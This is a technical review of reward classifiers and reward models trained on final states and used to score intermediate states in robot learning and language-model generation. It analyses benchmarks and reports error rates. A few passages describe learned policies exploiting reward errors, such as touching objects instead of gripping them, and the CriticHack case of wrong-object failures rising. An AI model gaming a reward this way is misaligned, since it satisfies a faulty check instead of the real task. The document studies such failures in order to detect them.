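The failures in step 3 are inferred, so they are correct only if the partner leaves nothing out. A person who mentioned the red cat but not the red thing would create a false failure.

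The classifier's input at step t is the observation o_t together with the change since the first observation, o_t − o_0. Colas and colleagues include the change "to provide a sense of time", because a single observation doesn't show whether a plant is bigger than it was at the start. With the change included, the current input shows whether the plant has grown, so the classifier doesn't need a record of earlier steps.

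But the change also varies with time. Every entry is zero at the start of an episode, and the hand can move at most 0.15 in either direction per step, within a square 2.4 wide. Small changes are therefore more common early in an episode than at the end, which adds to the shift between training and use.

Colas and colleagues compared two networks. The object-based network scores each object separately with the same weights and returns success if any score exceeds 0.5. The flat network processes the whole scene at once.

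### The test on 50,000 trajectories

For the test, Colas and colleagues collected 50,000 trajectories with a pre-trained policy. They trained each network on the final states and tested it on any state s_t, from t = 1 to T, of other episodes. These are the F1 scores, with standard deviations across training runs:

| Network | Known goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Object-based | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
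| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

An F1 score of 0.98 requires precision and recall of at least 0.96 each. Since F1 can't exceed 1, testing on all steps instead of only final states can have lowered the object-based network's score on known goals by at most 0.02. A reward function trained on final states can therefore also work on earlier ones.

The result also suggests that the object-based network learned whether the goal holds now rather than the probability that it will be reached, although labels on final states are compatible with both. A trained policy spends part of each episode approaching a goal that it will probably reach. A classifier that had learned the outcome probability would score many of those states as successes, which would lower its precision.

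However, the conditions were favourable. Episodes ended in varied states because there were so many goals, and the labels covered every known goal. The input was also much easier to interpret than a camera image, because it lists each object's type, position, colour and size, along with a flag for whether the hand is gripping it. To check "grasp red cat", the network only has to combine the type, the colour and the flag, and the flag means the same thing at step 5 as at the end.

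The scores are also averages over goals. With 192 known goals, an average of 0.98 could include three goals with an F1 of 0 if the rest were perfect. Pooling all goals into one score can hide even more failures on individual goals. *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) studied a simulated robot arm that had 51 goals and also learned its reward from final states. Its pooled precision and recall looked almost perfect from the beginning, but the averages of the per-goal scores took about 80,000 episodes to reach that level.

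### The missing comparison

The table has no scores on held-out final states, which hardly matters for the 0.98 but makes the other three scores hard to interpret. The flat network's 0.60 on known goals could mean that it did well on final states and failed on earlier ones, or that it was equally poor on both. Colas and colleagues' choice of the object-based network was reasonable in either case, but the scores don't show how much harm the shift from final to earlier states did.

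The 0.64 on new goals is similarly hard to interpret because the network faced unfamiliar goals and mostly intermediate states at once, and the table doesn't show their separate effects. The standard deviation is 0.22, so someone who trains only one network could easily get 0.45 or 0.85.

Some of the drop probably comes from the choice of new goals. In a companion paper, *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL*, Karch, Colas and colleagues (2020) relabelled trajectories from the same environment with "grasp" goals only. The object-based network scored 0.98 on known one-object goals and 0.94 on new ones, most of which recombined familiar words, as in "grasp red tree". Most of IMAGINE's new goals are harder because they involve growing plants, while the training goals mention growing only for animals. Another eight contain the word "flower", which never occurs in training. Those eight don't explain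 the whole drop, because the other 56 would average only 0.73 even if all eight scored 0.

In the companion paper, Karch and colleagues first collected 50,000 trajectories with random actions, but a classifier trained on them did poorly because some goals had too few successes. They then used trajectories from an agent that had learned alongside an object-based reward function. The good scores therefore depend on data from a policy that was already competent, and are little evidence of how well the classifier would do on states that a different policy would visit.

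Pooling all time steps hides where the errors are. If they cluster just before the agent reaches a goal, the policy could learn to stop short, even if the errors are rare overall. Colas and colleagues also don't give the share of successes among the test pairs, which affects F1.

Neither the rest of the IMAGINE paper nor the group's related work fills these gaps. During training, IMAGINE calculates the missing number, an F1 score on held-out endings, and stops updating the classifier when the score hasn't improved for ten epochs, but the paper doesn't report it. A separate figure breaks down the reward function's F1 by type of new goal, but doesn't separate endings from earlier states.

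Lair and colleagues tested their classifier on recent transitions that it hadn't trained on, and again did not score final states separately. They also compared it with the true reward function. An agent trained with the true reward reached a success rate of up to 98%. The agent trained with the learned reward learned the easier half of the goals just as quickly. Errors in the learned reward slowed it on the rest, but it eventually mastered almost all of them.

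Later work separates the effect of new goals from that of new states. Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, trained networks to judge whether a sentence is true at the end of a 30-step recording. Their simplest networks scored 0.82 on known sentences with new recordings and 0.79 on new sentences, so the new sentences added little difficulty in that task. The group also tested its networks on hard negatives, which are failures that look much like successes. These recordings contained the right object or the right action but didn't match the sentence, and scores fell by less than 5%.

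Every label still described the end of a complete recording, so this study does not compare final and intermediate states either. Testing the classifier on only the first 15 steps of each recording, with labels for step 15, would allow that comparison.

One of its results does concern the difference between "holds now" and "has held at some time". In this language, "was grasp red cat" means that the agent held the cat earlier and has since let go. Karch and colleagues removed all "was grasp" sentences from training but kept "was" with other verbs. Networks that processed each word separately scored close to zero on "was grasp". According to the paper, they had probably linked "grasp" directly to objects in the hand and ignored "was". Networks that first merged the sentence into a single vector scored 0.45 to 0.71 higher.

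### How relabelling can amplify errors

IMAGINE uses its classifier to choose goals as well as to reward them. For each transition, it scores 40 candidate goals and, with probability 0.5, substitutes one that the classifier considers achieved, if there is one. Suppose that none of the 40 is in fact achieved and that the classifier has a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

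1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33

A goal picked at random would earn a false reward only 1% of the time. If IMAGINE searches for a match half the time and otherwise picks at random, about 17% of such transitions get a false reward.

Transitions with true matches reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose half the transitions have no true match among the 40 candidates, the other half have two, and the program picks at random among the matches it finds. About a third of the chosen matches are then false, even if the classifier never misses a success.

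Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that is wrong about "grasp red cat" is probably wrong about "grasp any cat" in the same state. The chance of a false match would be 1% if all 40 errors always occurred together, and 40% if no two ever did. If the errors were independent, keeping the chance at 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.025%.

If 5% of the test pairs were successes, IMAGINE's F1 of 0.98 implies a false positive rate of at most about 0.2% and at most about an 8% chance of a false match. For new goals, an F1 of 0.64 allows a false positive rate of up to 6%, which would mean a 91% chance of a false match. These are upper limits because some of the errors may be missed successes rather than false positives.

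IMAGINE also generates goals by swapping words between known sentences, so the search does include new goals. It can produce 136 goals beyond the training set, but 80 of them are impossible, such as "grow red lamp", so any match with one of those is false. When Colas and colleagues added more meaningless goals, generating goals no longer significantly improved the policy's success on new goals. False rewards may have contributed, but the agent also had less time to practise useful goals.

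Agents can tolerate a lot of bad relabelling in some settings. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) used a grid world with instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", which specify four attributes. It relabelled failed episodes with correct instructions and then randomly changed some of the attributes. When each attribute had a 50% chance of changing, only one instruction in 16 was fully correct, but the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect relabelling. Even when each attribute had an 80% chance of changing, the agent did better than with no relabelling.

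This is encouraging, but the changes were random, and a classifier's errors can be systematic. If a classifier consistently labels touching a cat as gripping it, a policy can learn to touch cats without gripping them.

### Applying a description model to every state

Cideron and colleagues also trained a model on final states. Their instruction generator takes a final state and writes an instruction which that state fulfils. It learns only from the final states of successful episodes, and their method, HIGhER, applies it only to the final states of failed ones, never to intermediate states. The environment's own reward function computes the rewards. The generator's accuracy reached 78% after 5 million steps, and the agent did nearly as well as one with perfect relabelling.

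There is still some shift. Every ending in the generator's training data shows the agent picking up the right object, but an episode can also fail because time runs out before the agent picks up anything.

Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *ETHER*, warn that using HIGhER's generator mid-episode would probably cause unpredictable mistakes. They still tested a variant that does this, HIGhER+, because it removes the need for a given reward function. HIGhER+ generates an instruction for every state in a failed episode and gives a reward wherever the instruction is the same as the one for the final state.

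Suppose an episode ends with the agent picking up a blue ball. If the generator outputs "pick up the blue ball" for the state two steps earlier, when the ball is still in front of the agent, that state gets a false reward. A state can also miss a reward it should get, because one state can fulfil several instructions. If the generator outputs "pick up a ball" for one state and "pick up the blue ball" for another, HIGhER+ treats the two instructions as different goals even if both states fulfil both.

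After 200,000 steps, HIGhER+ succeeded in 16.0% of episodes, compared with 13.0% for the same agent without relabelling. Denamganaï and colleagues also tried teaching the generator that the last one, two or four states before a success fulfil no instruction. These versions scored 15.0%, 15.9% and 13.9%. With three runs each and standard deviations of up to 2.3 points, the ranking is uncertain. The paper doesn't report the generator's accuracy on intermediate states, so it's unclear whether the predicted mistakes occurred.

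ETHER itself trains two networks on states from whole episodes, rather than only final states, by having them play a game. One network, the speaker, describes a state in an invented language, and the other, the listener, has to pick that state out of a set or answer that it isn't there. The speaker then provides substitute goals, and the listener decides at each step whether the goal holds.

ETHER succeeded in 67.7% of episodes after a million observations. The same agent without relabelling succeeded in 58.0%, and one with a perfect relabeller and reward function in 74.4%. The standard errors were between 4 and 7 percentage points.

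Training on whole episodes fixes the coverage problem, but the listener may still learn the wrong meaning, because it learns whether a description fits a scene, and a scene can contain a blue ball that the agent hasn't picked up. ETHER is designed to align the invented language with the real instructions, but the speaker used the word for a visible colour in only 25% of test states and the word for a visible shape in only 16%.

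Denamganaï and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained pair can't accept every goal in every state or describe two training states in the same way. This rules out some useless rewards but doesn't make the reward correct. "Pick up the blue ball" should be true of many states, but a perfectly trained speaker would describe each one differently.

### A fuller test

A builder can find out what IMAGINE's table doesn't show by testing the classifier separately on final and earlier states, with both known and new goals. The test episodes must be new to the classifier, and every label should record whether the goal holds in that particular state. Code can provide these labels in a simulator, but people have to label a sample of states from a real robot.

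Here are invented results for an endpoint-trained classifier and 50-step episodes, with 10,000 pairs of state and goal in each column:

| Invented numbers | Final states, known goals | Earlier states, known goals | Final states, new goals | Earlier states, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Successes found | 980 | 388 | 800 | 312 |
| Failures scored as success | 18 | 96 | 180 | 480 |
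| Base rate | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| F1 score | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The full table shows that even for known goals, the false positive rate is five times as high on earlier states. A test like IMAGINE's would give only figures close to the 0.88 and 0.52, and the builder might conclude that new goals are the whole problem.

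Part of each fall in F1 comes from the change in base rate, and the rest comes from higher error rates. If the classifier kept the error rates it has on endings, a base rate of 4% would lower its F1 on known goals only from 0.98 to 0.97, so higher error rates account for nearly all of the fall to 0.88. For new goals, the change in base rate alone would lower F1 from 0.81 to 0.70, more than a third of the total fall.

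Next, the builder can break down the errors on earlier states by time step. For the known goals, the invented numbers might look like this:

| Steps (invented numbers) | Real successes | Failures | Failures scored as success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 10–39 | 200 | 5,800 | 80 | 1.4% |
| 40–49 | 200 | 1,800 | 12 | 0.7% |

Most of the errors occur in the middle of the episode, when the agent is often close to an object but hasn't gripped it. To check whether near-successes cause these errors, the builder collects 500 of them, such as states where an open gripper touches the right object. Suppose the classifier classifies 80 of these, or 16%, as successes.

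If near-successes make up 5% of the 9,600 failures in the table, they account for about 77 of the 96 errors. The other 19 errors are spread over 9,120 failures, a rate of 0.2%, the same as on final states. The builder now knows that near-successes are the states that need labels. The builder should score the 500 near-successes separately, because adding them to the random sample would exaggerate the overall error rate.

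Neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, so ten states from one episode provide less information than ten from different episodes. If episodes are easy to collect, the simplest solution is to take one random earlier state from each. The builder should also report scores for each goal and repeat the test with several trained networks, because IMAGINE's scores on new goals varied a lot between runs.

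Another control is to train the same network on an equal number of labelled states from random steps. If its F1 on earlier states with known goals rises from 0.88 to 0.97, the network is good enough and training only on final states caused the errors. If F1 stays at 0.88, labels from random steps aren't enough, and the builder should check the network, its inputs or the accuracy of the labels. The same control would show whether IMAGINE's flat network scored 0.60 because of the shift or because it couldn't learn the task.

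## What tests of robot reward models show

IMAGINE's test had no scores on held-out endings, so it couldn't show how much accuracy a classifier loses on earlier states. A November 2026 benchmark by Liang and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. They tested 27 evaluators on recordings of real robots, checking how well the final scores rank whole attempts and whether scores during an attempt rise and fall with the state of the task. Some evaluators, most clearly RoboReward, did well on the first test and badly on the second.

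### How RoboReward grades a video

Most current robot reward models are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text and return text or a number. The number can be a percentage of the task completed, an estimate of the seconds remaining or a comparison between two frames. RoboReward returns a grade. It takes a video of an attempt and the instruction, and grades the final state from 1 to 5:

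1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. The result is nearly right, with one minor requirement unmet.
5. Every requirement is met.

The developers chose this scale after tests in simulation. Policies trained on a learned five-grade reward improved almost as fast as those trained on the true reward, while a learned success-or-failure reward worked much worse. A continuous score worked as well as five grades, but people find five grades easier to assign consistently.

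Most of the training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million successful robot demonstrations, so they have a grade of 5. To make examples with lower grades, the developers kept the video and changed the instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has made partial progress on putting the pepper on a shelf and none on cleaning the pot. The developers also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction. A second model checked the grades and rejected those that didn't fit the scale. RoboArena adds attempts by robot policies, including natural failures, with scores given by humans. The training set has 45,072 graded examples.

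RoboReward is endpoint-trained, because every label judges how a video ends. But the shortened videos end in the middle of successful attempts, so the model also learns from many intermediate states. This partly fixes the coverage problem. However, a later cut of a successful attempt rarely deserves a lower grade than an earlier one, so examples of lost progress, such as a cup that reaches the shelf and then falls off, would have to come mostly from RoboArena.

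*RoboReward* compares 22 models on 2,831 test videos whose grades people had verified. Its version with 8 billion parameters had the lowest average error, 0.67 of a grade, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.89 for the network it was trained from. The version with 4 billion parameters had an error of 0.85, which rose to 1.08 when shortened videos were left out of its training data. On the RoboArena test videos, its error was 0.81 with or without them. The test set also included videos shortened by the same procedure, so part of the overall gain may come from the similarity between training and test data. The ablation gives little evidence that shortened videos help with natural failures.

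The developers also used the 8B version to train policies on a real robot arm, with one reward at the end of each episode. Success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. With human rewards, success reached 75% and 90%. These experiments show that the model's grades are useful at the end of an episode, but don't test them at earlier steps.

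### A benchmark in which credit can fall

Liang and colleagues' benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies. Annotators marked when the robot completed part of a task, failed an attempt or undid earlier work, and a program converted these events into a score over time. The score falls if, for example, the robot knocks away an object that has to stay in place. The labels are therefore close to "holds now", extended to tasks with several parts.

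The main test compares changes in each evaluator's score with changes in the label, one second at a time. The label changes 17,381 times, and 1,702 of these changes (about 10%) are falls. If the label changes and the evaluator's score doesn't, the test counts a miss.

One control always answers "rising", so it never detects a fall, but it is right 90% of the time. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls, is 0.47, which is higher than that of half of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with a single camera. Another control ignores the video and returns the elapsed time as its score. It gets a perfect result on a common measure, the correlation between scores and time in successful videos.

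Recall alone is misleading too. Predicting falls by coin flip would detect half of them, but only a tenth of the predicted falls would be real.

### Good filters that miss falls

When Liang and colleagues ranked attempts by RoboReward-4B's final score, 93% of the top tenth were fully completed, compared with 47% of a random selection. They then gave RoboReward 16 prefixes of each video and had it grade each prefix as if it were a complete attempt. The resulting scores detected only 4.4% of the falls.

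| Evaluator | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real | F1 for falls | Endpoint ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 4% | 21% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Robometer-4B | 26% | 18% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 27% | 28% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 47% | 17% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% | 0.34 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 24% | 74% | 0.37 | 0.70 |
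| Coin flip (calculated) | 50% | 10% | 0.16 | – |
| Elapsed time only | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final scores rank every pair of attempts at the same task correctly and 0 if there is no overall agreement. RoboReward's 0.31 is modest for such a good filter, partly because many attempts get the same grade and ties don't count as agreement.

Robometer, which estimates progress and success for each frame, was an even better filter. Every attempt it ranked in the top tenth was fully completed. It detected six times as many falls as RoboReward but missed about three-quarters of all falls.

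VLAC-Cut's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of RoboReward's. It has the highest F1 for falls of any specialised evaluator that uses a single camera, but it judges some endings poorly. Liang and colleagues collected 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motion without the intended effect or broke a condition of the task. VLAC-Cut gave half of them a final score typical of completed attempts. Robometer did so for three, and Flora-Rewarder for one.

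Judging final states and judging each step are therefore related but separate abilities. Across the specialised evaluators, the rank correlation between endpoint ranking and F1 for falls is 0.45. A model chosen for how well it scores final states could easily be poor at scoring each step.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, was the best evaluator overall, but its results depended on how it was asked to judge progress. When it scored all the frames of a video together, three-quarters of the drops in progress it predicted were real, but it detected only a quarter of the real drops. When it had to say whether the second of two frames showed more or less progress, it detected more drops but also raised more false alarms.

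### How much of this does endpoint training explain?

Several factors besides RoboReward's training, which used only final states, account for part of its failure at earlier steps.

RoboReward's five grades may be too coarse to register small changes. The published precision and recall imply that its score dropped on about 75 of the 1,702 falls, rose on about 280 and stayed the same on about 1,350 (79%). Sampling may account for some of the unchanged scores, since 16 prefixes of a 110-second video are about seven seconds apart.

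Coarse grades don't explain why the score moved in the wrong direction almost four-fifths of the times it changed. If the score had changed on every fall and been right at the same rate, it would have detected about 21% of falls, still fewer than Robometer did.

Flora-Rewarder also grades each prefix from 1 to 5 as a complete attempt. Liang and colleagues averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so equal chances of 3 and 4 count as 3.5. With this finer score, Flora-Rewarder detected 47% of the falls, but a smaller share of its predicted falls were real than of RoboReward's. The finer score therefore mostly led it to predict more falls, both real and false. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, because Flora-Rewarder is much larger and was also trained on step-level labels.

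The results also depend on how the benchmark defines a fall. About half of the falls (863) mark the end of a failed attempt, because the labelling program gives temporary credit while the robot tries something and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A strict "holds now" classifier would return 0 throughout the attempt. This is correct by the classifier's own definition, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release. Only 66, from seven attempts, involve the loss of something the robot had achieved.

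RoboReward detected none of those 66 losses, and coarse grades are a weaker explanation here. In a task with four equal parts, losing one part lowers the label by 0.25, which is a full grade. Robometer, a model of the same size, detected 55% of these losses while predicting falls on only about 15% of all changes. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that RoboReward's training data is part of the problem, since its shortened videos contain few losses, if any. But seven attempts are a small sample. If the 66 falls were independent, a model that detects 4.4% of falls would miss all of them about one time in 20.

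Training on intermediate states doesn't guarantee good results either. VLAC-Cut was trained on videos with failures and recoveries, but it detected only 15% of the lost achievements. The progress version of Large Reward Models scores individual frames, but its score stayed the same at 73% of the label changes, the same share as for RoboReward.

Some step-level training also rewards the passage of time, because developers use time as an easily obtained label for progress. Liang and colleagues looked at attempts that went backward or ended incomplete. Robometer's score correlated more with elapsed time than with the task state in 75% of these attempts, and RoboReward's did in about 70%. The two correlations usually differed only slightly.

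Incomplete camera views explain less of RoboReward's result. About a third of the videos show only part of what an evaluator needs to judge the task. On the same label changes, RoboReward's macro-F1 was 0.19 with a reduced view and 0.25 with a sufficient one, which is still far below the score of the "always rising" rule.

Extra camera views matter more for some other models. They raised the F1 for falls from 0.24 to 0.32 for the 4B version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which compares pairs of frames. Some of this gain may come from using the model as intended, because the single-camera test filled its three image slots with copies of one picture. None of the evaluators could indicate that the decisive view was missing.

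The benchmark can't isolate the effect of endpoint training because none of its 27 evaluators is a copy of RoboReward trained on labels for every step. A builder could first give RoboReward a prefix for every second and average its grades, as Liang and colleagues did for Flora-Rewarder. This requires no new training and would show how many misses come from coarse grades and sparse sampling. The builder could then train two copies of the same network on equal numbers of examples, with labelled losses in only one set. If only the copy trained on labelled losses detects losses in new videos, the lack of such examples was a cause of the misses.

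### States that look almost finished

A model can signal success too early even if it wasn't trained on endpoints. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on every prefix of three demonstrations per task. On a simulated task of moving a can, the model classified every real success correctly, but it also classified 26.1% of the earlier prefixes as successes. On pick-and-place tasks, it often classified the task as complete as soon as the robot picked up the object.

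Gumbsch and colleagues then had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, adding visible conditions for success, and kept the wording that worked best. The false positives disappeared, but the judge now missed 31.2% of the real successes. The network hadn't changed, so at least some of its early errors came from how the instruction described success. The researchers counted false positives on the same demonstrations that the method used to choose the wording, so new attempts could be harder to judge.

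Reference pictures can also help. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model on 20 images of a simulated arm turning a faucet (the paper calls the task both faucet-close and faucet-open). Ten images showed successes, and the other ten were hard negatives, in which the arm was in almost the same position but hadn't touched the faucet. With only the instruction and the image, the model was right 42% of the time. When it also received pictures of the scene before and after a successful attempt, it was right every time.

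The sample is so small that a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in 20. On a second set of 20 images, where the arm was in a different position from the one in the reference picture, the model correctly classified two of the ten successes and eight of the ten failures. This is no better than guessing and suggests that the model relied partly on the arm's position, as the "arm withdrawn" rule does in the cup example. Liu and colleagues found that RoboReward, when tested on a real robot, also had difficulty distinguishing near-successes from successes.

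Wrong placements cause similar errors in Liang and colleagues' benchmark. When general-purpose models scored whole videos, they detected 12–39% of the declines in task progress after a drop or failed release, but at most 6% of the 54 declines after the robot misplaced an object. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. A policy can learn to exploit such errors. In the CriticHack experiment, training on a fixed learned reward could increase both real successes and wrong-object failures.

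### Endings from other robots

A model that judges endings well on one dataset may not do so on new data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 completed attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Each model classified each attempt as a success or a failure. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

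The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. RoboReward-8B averaged 0.62, lower than five of the six general-purpose models and just under the 0.63 of Guardian, a model built to detect robot failures. RoboReward-8B scored 0.71 on 69 videos from its own data source, and between 0.48 and 0.82 on the other sources that contain both successes and failures.

These results are consistent with RoboReward's first place on its own benchmark, which measured the error in its grades. Converting a grade into a label of success or failure requires a cut-off, and the right cut-off may differ between sources. RoboReward's errors overlapped most with those of two detectors that label almost everything a failure, which suggests that it mostly misclassified real successes as failures. But on a source with 30 scripted failures and no successes, it classified all 30 as successes.

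Accuracy also depended on the kind of evidence a task required. Models did well when an object's movement showed whether the task had succeeded, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact. A fully inserted peg may differ from one that stops just short of its hole by only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first find the part of the image that would show the outcome and then judge a crop of it. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, raising average accuracy from 0.77 to 0.80. On the assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

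## Scoring unfinished text with reward models trained on complete answers

Developers of language models also train reward models on finished answers and apply them to unfinished ones. Studies of how well this works measured different things, so their results are mostly compatible even though they look contradictory. In one study, standard reward models did about as well as chance at picking the better of two half-written answers. In others, the scores of unfinished and finished answers correlated strongly.

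### From episodes to answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the prefix (the text so far), the action is the next token, and the final state is the complete answer.

Developers usually train the reward model r on pairs of complete answers to the same prompt x, where a person or another model preferred the answer y_w to the answer y_l. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

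L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that y_w is better. The network produces an output at every token, but the loss uses only the last one, as Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Training therefore constrains the earlier outputs only indirectly. The loss also depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to all of their scores would not change it.

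Developers use the reward model's scores for unfinished text in two main ways. In guided search, the language model generates several continuations, and a program keeps the one that gives the highest-scoring prefix. In credit assignment, the change in score after each step measures how much that step helped.

Of the four possible meanings of an intermediate score, the one based on the eventual outcome fits text most naturally, because text differs from robot episodes in two ways. Unlike a single camera image, a prefix contains its whole history, including any earlier claim that later text corrects. A prefix also seldom has a "goal reached" state. For example, it makes little sense to ask whether half an apology letter has achieved its goal.

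### The expected final score

For a prefix y_0…y_k and a policy π that writes the rest, this target is the average final score over all the ways the answer could continue:

V^π(x, y_0…y_k) = E_π[ r(x, y) | x, y_0…y_k ]

Suppose pens cost £3, notebooks cost £5, and the prompt asks for the price of four pens and two notebooks. The prefix is "Four pens cost £12." For simplicity, assume the answer can continue in only four ways, with final scores from 0 to 9. The table gives the probability of each continuation for a strong and a weak language model, and for the strong model after a different prefix, "Four pens cost £14. Checking that:".

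| Continuation | Final score | Strong model, correct prefix | Weak model, correct prefix | Strong model, prefix with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right total, clear | 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Right total, hard to follow | 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong total | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No total | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Expected final score** | | 6.1 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| **No error so far** | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

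If the strong model continues the correct prefix, the expected score is 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.1. The expected score is only 2.9 if the weak model continues the same prefix, so a prefix has no expected score until the builder specifies which model will finish the answer.

The last row shows a different target, whether the text so far is free of errors. The prefix with the £14 fails this test, but its expected score is almost as high as the correct prefix's because the strong model usually fixes the mistake. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers call both kinds of scorer "process reward models". Their own model estimates whether each step is correct.

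Nikulkov gives an example from a real model trained to predict the expected final score. The prompt was to list the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer contained a 10 where the 8 should be. The score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as the remaining numbers turned out to be right, whereas a "no error so far" score would have dropped to 0 and stayed there.

A builder can also score a prefix as if it were the whole answer. This score is a third quantity, because "Four pens cost £12." is a good way to begin an answer to the question even though it is a poor answer by itself. Liang and colleagues did this with robot videos, using RoboReward to grade each prefix as a complete attempt.

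### Evidence of a mismatch

Nikulkov trained standard reward models from seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given two complete answers, the reward models picked the preferred one 84–94% of the time. When Nikulkov used their outputs from halfway through each answer, they picked the preferred answer only 48–60% of the time.

When Nikulkov trained the two largest models on the same data with a loss that also covers the earlier tokens, they reached 89% at the halfway point. Most of the information needed to tell which answer will be better is therefore available in the first half, and the low scores on half-answers arose mostly because standard training had not taught the models to use it there. The halfway test may slightly overstate performance, because cutting each answer at its midpoint reveals its final length, which a program guiding the writing would not know.

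Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, studied a stricter property that they call score consistency. It requires that if complete answer y¹ scores at least as high as complete answer y², every prefix of y¹ scores at least as high as the prefix of y² with the same length. They proved that guided search with such a reward model can find the answer the model scores highest. They also tested existing reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The prefix of the preferred answer scored higher in only 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50.

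These numbers look worse than they are, because 100% is not a realistic target. Suppose prefixes A and B have the same length, and each can lead to a final score of 9 or 1. An answer that starts with A and scores 9 beats one that starts with B and scores 1, so score consistency requires A to score at least as high as B. The reverse case also occurs, so A and B must score the same. This applies to any two prefixes whose possible results overlap in this way, even if one is much more likely to end well, so a model that returned the exact expected final score would fail the test.

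The preferences in HH-RLHF are hard to predict even from complete answers. Nikulkov's standard model, trained and tested on this data, got 72% of complete pairs right. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compare the prefixes in place of human judges. The two models' choices matched the preference for the complete answers less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. On this data, much of the shortfall probably comes from missing information rather than from the reward model.

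Errors in scoring prefixes can still lower a language model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model with 1 billion parameters solved 54.0% without guidance, but only 45.5% when Xie and colleagues used a standard reward model to guide its choice of every token. A model with 3 billion parameters fell from 61.5% to 55.0%. With another search method, which scored longer chunks of text, the two models solved 57.5% and 65.5%. The methods differ in other ways too, but guidance from a standard reward model seems riskier when it acts on every token.

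Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the second half of the steps from solutions to maths problems. They had a language model write several solutions to each problem, used a reward model to choose one, and measured how often the chosen solution was right:

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Chosen by complete solution | Chosen by first half |
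|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 64.6% |
| Llama 8B, process | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.6% |

The solutions in the first row came from a stronger language model than those in the other two. When the reward models scored only the first half of each solution, selection with the Skywork model lost nearly all its benefit. Selection with the Llama outcome model, which was trained only on whether final answers were right, kept 7.8 of its 10.4 points of benefit, and selection with the Llama process model kept 4.9 of 8.2.

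This is weak evidence against endpoint training. Even a perfect judge would do worse with half a solution, because the other half may contain a mistake. The endpoint-trained model's performance also fell less than that of its process-trained counterpart. Xu and colleagues also found that removing the question reduced the Skywork result only from 66.5% to 66.1%. Evidently, a model can rank finished solutions fairly well by their internal consistency, without checking whether they answer the question.

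### What the high correlations mean

Two other studies found that prefix scores correlate strongly with final scores. In one of them, *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote five answers to each instruction in UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts. The reward model ArmoRM scored the first 100 tokens of each answer and then the whole answer, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.81.

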